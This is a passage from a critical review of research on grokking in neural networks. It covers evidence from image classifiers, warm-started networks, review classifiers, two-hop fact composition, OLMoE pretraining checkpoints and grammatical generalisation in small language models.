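The network had probably not yet reached a low training loss. While the penalty was active, |φ| was 1 and |W| could not exceed 50, so with ten classes κ could be at most 50² × 0.9 = 2,250. Just before the penalty ended, κ was 2,210. At that value, fewer than 2% of the images could have had a fully confident prediction, so the cross-entropy loss must still have been substantial. The later improvement may have come partly from the network being able to lower that loss once the penalty ended.

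The experiment shows that this penalty harms generalisation on CIFAR-10, and Han and colleagues conclude that flatness is necessary for generalisation. But the experiment can't separate sharpness from the other effects of keeping the network's predictions uncertain. Han and colleagues also leave open how far such artificial delays share the mechanism of standard grokking.

### Faster training without a plateau

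In *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?*, Harwani (2026) disputes that conclusion using sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). SAM lowers the highest loss it can find within a distance ρ of the current weights, which favours flat solutions. On modular addition, none of the 180 runs with SAM alone generalised, although they found the flattest solutions. Nearly all runs with weight decay generalised, and adding SAM made them do so up to four times as fast, measured in epochs. Each SAM step needs two gradient calculations, so the speedup measured in computation is about half as large.

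The failures show that flatness isn't sufficient for generalisation, but Han and colleagues had not claimed that it was. The measurements of networks that did generalise are more relevant to whether flatness is necessary. In one setting, networks with nearly perfect validation accuracy had an average κ of 1,754, while networks that had only memorised averaged 48. As Harwani points out, κ can change with a network's confidence while its answers stay the same, so this comparison is uncertain.

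Harwani trained ResNets with 10 and 18 layers on CIFAR-10 and defined the transition as the first epoch with at least 99% training accuracy and 75% validation accuracy. Using SAM with weight decay, the networks generally reached this point sooner as ρ increased, up to a point. The paper calls this a faster grokking transition, but it reports only the speed-up and doesn't establish that the baseline had a plateau. A network that reached 75% validation accuracy early and 99% training accuracy only later, which is the reverse of grokking, could have the same transition epoch as one that grokked.

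The validation target is also close to the 78% that Han and colleagues reached on CIFAR-10 without data augmentation, so part of the time may be spent gaining the last few percentage points of accuracy in ordinary learning. Reporting separately when training and validation accuracy reached their targets would show whether there was a delay. Until then, the result is best interpreted as faster learning on CIFAR-10.

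### Warm-started classifiers

A network can also generalise poorly because of what it learned earlier. Warm-starting means continuing to train an existing network when more data arrive, instead of starting again from random weights. Lyle and colleagues trained convolutional networks on 10% or 50% of CIFAR-10 for 70 epochs, then on the whole training set for another 70. With an ordinary training schedule, these networks still ended with lower test accuracy than networks that had all the data from the beginning.

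Lyle and colleagues closed this gap by raising the learning rate again for the second period while keeping the weight norm from growing. The final test accuracy then no longer depended on how much data the network had started with. Raising the learning rate without controlling the norm worked less well. The weight updates were similar in size, but the features changed less in the second period. Changing only the final layer's learning rate made no noticeable difference, which suggests that the problem was in the features rather than the readout.

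They conjecture that the same process lets a network replace memorising features during grokking and outdated features after a warm start. The similarity is plausible, since raising the effective learning rate also triggered generalisation in their modular addition experiments. But the baseline on CIFAR-10 still had a gap when training ended, rather than a plateau followed by a spontaneous rise, and the method that closed the gap changed the learning rate just as new data arrived. Training the warm-started networks for much longer on the full dataset, without raising the learning rate, would show whether they eventually close the gap on their own.

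## Evidence from language models

In *Omnigrok*, Liu and colleagues conjectured that grokking is easier to observe on tasks where generalisation depends heavily on representations learned from scratch. Language seems to be such a task, because a language model starts with random word embeddings and can do little until it has better ones. But Liu and colleagues had seen no clear signs of grokking in large language models, and they suggested two reasons. The best representation of language may be much messier than the line or circle that solves addition. Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word in a large body of text, also gives the model good representations before it starts on a new task.

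The second reason applies only to what a model learns after pretraining. A delay could still occur in a small model trained from scratch on one language task, or during pretraining itself.

### Review classifiers with enlarged weights

The LSTM in *Omnigrok* generalised after only a slight delay on IMDb film reviews. Zhu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective*, found a much longer delay on the same dataset with a one-layer transformer. They multiplied its initial weights by α = 10, set the learning rate to 0.001 and weight decay to 0.01, and switched off dropout. Training accuracy was close to 100% by step 20,000. Test accuracy stayed near 50%, which is chance level, until about step 350,000, when it jumped to about 87%.

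Here the training set is fixed, so training accuracy shows directly when the model has fitted it. The delay is also about as long as one would expect from weight decay. If the best norm is near the standard one, the weight-norm formula gives ln 10/(0.001 × 0.01), or about 230,000 steps. The model may therefore have spent most of the delay shrinking its enlarged weights, which makes the run weak evidence for the conjecture about embeddings. All the review experiments used enlarged weights.

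Ootani calculated the best test accuracy that an incomplete addition table allows, but nobody can do the same for a set of reviews, because sentiment has no exact rule. Zhu and colleagues therefore define the critical data size as the size of the smallest training set with which a model both fits its training data and reaches a chosen accuracy on the test set. On addition modulo 113, they found the familiar pattern of a long delay before generalization near this size and no delay well above it.

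On IMDb, more data raised test accuracy from about 67% to 80%, but the time to generalise levelled off near 400,000 steps, so the delay persisted even with the largest training set, 21,072 reviews. On Yelp, which has 352,232 training reviews, the delay disappeared with enough data and appeared only when the training set was cut to 10%. That cut lowered accuracy by only about 5%, so the critical size for Yelp depends heavily on the chosen accuracy.

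Zhu and colleagues also found that larger models needed more data to reach 80% on IMDb. But they used the same α for every model, and its effect may have varied with model size.

One hypothesis is that large language models also grok, but too quickly for anyone to notice, and that small datasets, large initial weights and weak weight decay would slow the process enough to make it visible. The hypothesis is hard to test this way, because the same changes can create a delay that would not otherwise exist.

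### Questions that combine two facts

Language models often know two facts but fail to combine them. A model may know who Barack's wife is and when Michelle was born, but still be unable to say directly when Barack's wife was born. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) studied such two-hop questions with invented facts in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*. They gave each of 2,000 entities 20 random relations to other entities. They then trained a standard eight-layer transformer on all 40,000 of these single facts and on some of the two-hop facts that follow from 95% of them.

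By about step 14,000, the model fitted over 99% of its training data, but its accuracy on unseen two-hop facts had not exceeded 9.2%. That accuracy became almost perfect after about 50 times as many steps. The delay is as clear as those measured on arithmetic, and it didn't require enlarged starting weights. But the data are nearly as rule-like as arithmetic, since every entity and relation is a single token and one exact rule determines every two-hop answer.

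The length of the delay depended on φ, the number of two-hop training facts per single fact. The run above had φ = 7.2. At φ = 18, the model reached 96.7% test accuracy before it finished fitting the training data. When Wang and colleagues added more entities but kept φ fixed, the gap between the training and test curves, measured in epochs, hardly changed. They conclude that the distribution of the training data matters, not its size, and that this contradicts earlier accounts based on a critical data size.

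The contradiction is smaller than it looks. The 38,000 facts available for combination yield about 722,000 two-hop facts, or 19 for each single fact. A φ of 7.2 therefore corresponds to 38% of the possible two-hop facts, and a φ of 18 to 95%. Adding entities at a fixed φ changes neither this share nor the number of examples per fact. In the effective theory of addition, the critical number of examples also grows in proportion to the number of symbols, so a larger training set shouldn't help if there is proportionally more to learn.

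To find the mechanism, Wang and colleagues decoded the model's hidden states into words and swapped individual states between inputs to see which swaps changed the answer. After grokking, the lower layers looked up the first fact and passed on the entity that links the two, such as Michelle, and the upper layers then looked up the second fact. Before grokking, the model seemed to store each two-hop answer separately. At φ = 7.2, that requires storing about 314,000 facts, while the two-step method requires at most 80,000. Weight decay favours the solution that stores fewer facts, and stronger decay did make the model generalise sooner.

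The same mechanism explains why the model never learned to combine the remaining 5% of facts, even after two million training steps. Training had never used them as the second step of an inference, so the model had not stored them in its upper layers. It did generalise to such facts when the task was to compare an attribute of two entities, such as their ages, because both lookups then happen in the same layers.

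A late rise in accuracy doesn't always come with this mechanism. In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeated the two-hop task with a transformer that reuses weights across layers and can learn to combine the held-back facts. It fitted its training data after about 100,000 steps but answered questions combining those facts reliably only after a million. When they added training questions that used each held-back fact in both positions, the model learned the same two-step method within 300,000 steps. The accuracy curve still looked like grokking when the added questions used these facts only in the second position, but the linking entity didn't appear in the middle layers.

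After further training on 2,000 new facts, the models that had learned the two-step method could use a new fact as the first step but not as the second. The models that had not learned the method failed to combine new facts with old ones at all. He and colleagues conclude that waiting for a model to grok is worthwhile only when two-hop training questions are scarce. But their added questions also make the test easier, because the held-back facts no longer appear in an unfamiliar position.

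### Adding synthetic facts to a real question set

In *Grokking in the Wild*, Abramov, Steinbauer and Kasneci (2025) applied the same idea to 2WikiMultiHopQA, a set of questions that each require several facts from Wikipedia to answer. The dataset contains only about one two-hop fact for every two single facts, so φ is about 0.5. They used a language model to write more facts and questions, then trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch for up to about 300,000 steps.

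| Task | Original facts and questions | After additions | φ | Accuracy on facts never combined in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 120 and 60 | 1,000 and 8,000 | 8 | 96% |
| Composition | 200 and 100 | 800 and 5,000 | 6.25 | 7% |

Without the additions, the model scored 59% on comparison and 3% on composition. This matches the result on invented facts, where a standard transformer generalised to held-back facts on comparison but not on composition. The model still reached 93% on composition for new combinations of facts that it had already combined in other ways.

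Abramov and colleagues take 100% training accuracy as the sign of memorisation. They describe a late jump in test accuracy on the comparison task but don't quantify the delay. They chose the best of three seeds, whose results varied by one or two percentage points.

The high score is also weak evidence about natural language. More than 99% of the comparison questions were synthetic, and the facts were short triplets, such as a museum, the word "country" and France. A typical question asks whether two places are in the same country, so the model only has to learn each place's country and check whether the two match. When the facts came in full paragraphs, the model learned more slowly and improved only modestly on facts it had never combined. The experiment extends grokking to real names and a few real questions, but the task still follows a simple rule.

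### What counts as fitted when a model sees each text once

These experiments all repeat a fixed training set many times, so a network can fit it without generalising. Large language models train on most of their pretraining text only once, so the loss on each new batch, measured before the model trains on it, is a loss on unseen text. There can't be a long period in which this loss is low but the model predicts similar new text badly.

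A delay can still occur between two narrower measurements. Language-model studies after *Omnigrok* either compare the overall loss with performance on a particular skill or check whether the model has fitted each individual example.

*Language Models "Grok" to Copy* (2024) reports that pretraining loss falls rapidly, while the ability to copy text from earlier in the input lags behind and then rises abruptly. Regularisation made this ability develop sooner or become stronger. However, the lag is between average performance on all text and performance on one skill. A model can predict many common words without copying, so the early fall in loss doesn't show that it had already fitted the examples that require copying.

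### Memorised texts in OLMoE

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, defined memorisation for individual texts. They studied ten checkpoints of OLMoE, a public language model with seven billion weights that sends each input through a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. A text x counts as memorised from step t* if, at every later checkpoint t,

ℓ_x(t) ≤ ε and |ℓ_x(t) − ℓ_x(T)| ≤ δ,

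where ℓ_x is the average loss per token and T the final checkpoint. They set δ to 0.05 and chose ε for each subject so that 20 to 25% of the sampled texts qualified before the end.

This is a much weaker condition than fitting an arithmetic table. For chemistry texts, Li and colleagues tried values of ε from 1.5 to 2.0. At a loss of 2.0, the model gives the correct next token a typical probability of e⁻², or about 14%. A text can also meet the condition before the model has trained on it, in which case the low loss reflects generalisation. Li and colleagues acknowledge that earlier work might have called this generalisation, but they count it as memorisation.

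Li and colleagues briefly fine-tuned each checkpoint to follow instructions, then measured generalisation on benchmarks in mathematics, code, common sense and chemistry. Different texts met the condition at different times, and benchmark accuracy improved steadily only after many had met it. Li and colleagues conclude that grokking of the whole dataset at once doesn't occur in pretraining, but that "local" grokking does. Muckatira and colleagues object that the fine-tuning makes it unclear whether pretraining alone produced the improvement.

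To show local grokking, they grouped texts by the step at which the model memorised them and benchmark questions by the step from which it answered them consistently. They then paired text groups with question groups of similar content. In the four pairs they plot for mathematics, accuracy jumps well after the loss has levelled off, and the delay is longer for texts memorised later.

The shape of these curves follows largely from how Li and colleagues chose the groups. Each group of texts has a flat loss after t* by definition. A group of questions that the model starts to answer consistently at the same step will show a jump at that step, even if accuracy on the whole benchmark rises gradually. The grouping doesn't fix whether the jump comes after the loss flattens, but they made that order more likely by focusing on texts memorised early. They therefore infer the delay from matched groups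 rather than measuring it on a training set and a test set of the same kind. Comparing each group with similar texts that the model never trained on would be a better test.

They also found that the routes texts take through the experts kept changing after the loss on those texts had levelled off. Texts on the same subject came to use more similar routes, and the average difference between routes had a correlation of −0.93 to −0.98 with benchmark accuracy. This is good evidence that a model can keep changing internally while its loss stays flat. But the correlations are based on at most ten checkpoints, and any two quantities that change steadily during training will be strongly correlated over so few.

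### Grammar with and without exposure

Muckatira and colleagues built a closer equivalent of a training and test set. They used BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical, and counted the model as correct if it gave the grammatical one the higher probability. From each pair they took the phrase that contains the contrast, such as "this sketch" and "this sketches". They classed the pair as exposed if either version appeared word for word in the pretraining text.

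The main model had 60 million weights and trained for 2,000 steps on about 200 million tokens of web text. The lag is the number of training steps between reaching 80% accuracy on exposed pairs and reaching 80% on unexposed pairs.

| Contrast | Exposed pairs | Unexposed pairs | Lag in steps, three seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun, set 1 | 873 | 127 | 500, 200, 100 |
| Determiner and noun, set 2 | 883 | 117 | 0, 0, 0 |
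| Subject and verb, set 1 | 383 | 617 | 500, 300, 400 |
| Subject and verb, set 2 | 476 | 524 | 300, 900, not reached |
| Irregular past participles | 234 | 766 | 500, 600, 500 |
| Raising with "there" | 254 | 681 | 500, 400, 400 |

Muckatira and colleagues checked that the lags were not due to chance by comparing each one with the lags from 1,000 random splits of the same sizes. Five of the six contrasts had a significant lag in at least two seeds. The researchers left the sixth out of their main analysis, so their statement that the delay occurs across five phenomena omits the one eligible contrast that did not show it. The other 61 contrasts in BLiMP did not qualify, mostly because the model learned them too early or never reached 80%.

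The random splits also guard against a bias that comes with small test sets. Ootani found that the best of about 150 measurements on 30 test examples sometimes appeared to exceed the highest possible accuracy, because there were so many chances to score well. The first crossing of a threshold has a similar bias, but splits of the same size share it.

The comparison between exposed and unexposed pairs doesn't control for word frequency. A phrase that appears in the pretraining text probably consists of more common words than one that doesn't, and a model learns common words sooner. The lag could then occur even if seeing the exact phrase made no difference. Comparing pairs with equally common words would separate the two explanations. The timing of exposure is another problem, because a phrase counts as exposed even if it first appears near step 2,000, long after the model has passed 80%.

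There is also no sign that the model had finished fitting its data before it generalised. The pretraining loss fell throughout, from 7.59 at step 100 to 4.00 at step 2,000. On the first determiner set, the average log-probability advantage of the grammatical sentence rose from −2.34 at step 200 to 0.57 at step 600 and 3.12 at step 2,000. This looks like gradual learning that reaches familiar phrases first. None of the lags meets the 1,000-step minimum in the 2022 working definition, although a 2,000-step run leaves little room for a lag that long. Muckatira and colleagues themselves call the effect an analogue of grokking.

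The lag also appeared in models with 35 and 130 million weights. The smaller model generalised sooner on most contrasts. The paper attributes this to the model's limited capacity, but that model also trained at twice the learning rate.

Inside the 60-million-weight model, a few attention heads began to link the word that changes to the word that determines its form. On the first determiner set, the average attention from the noun to its determiner, which can range from 0 to 1, rose by 0.81 in one head. The differences between the representations of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences also spread over more directions after the model had generalised. In the arithmetic transformer of *Towards Understanding Grokking*, the effective dimension of the embeddings fell when the model generalised. The two measurements are not directly comparable, but they are no evidence that language models learn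 a compact representation of grammar as the arithmetic transformer does of addition.
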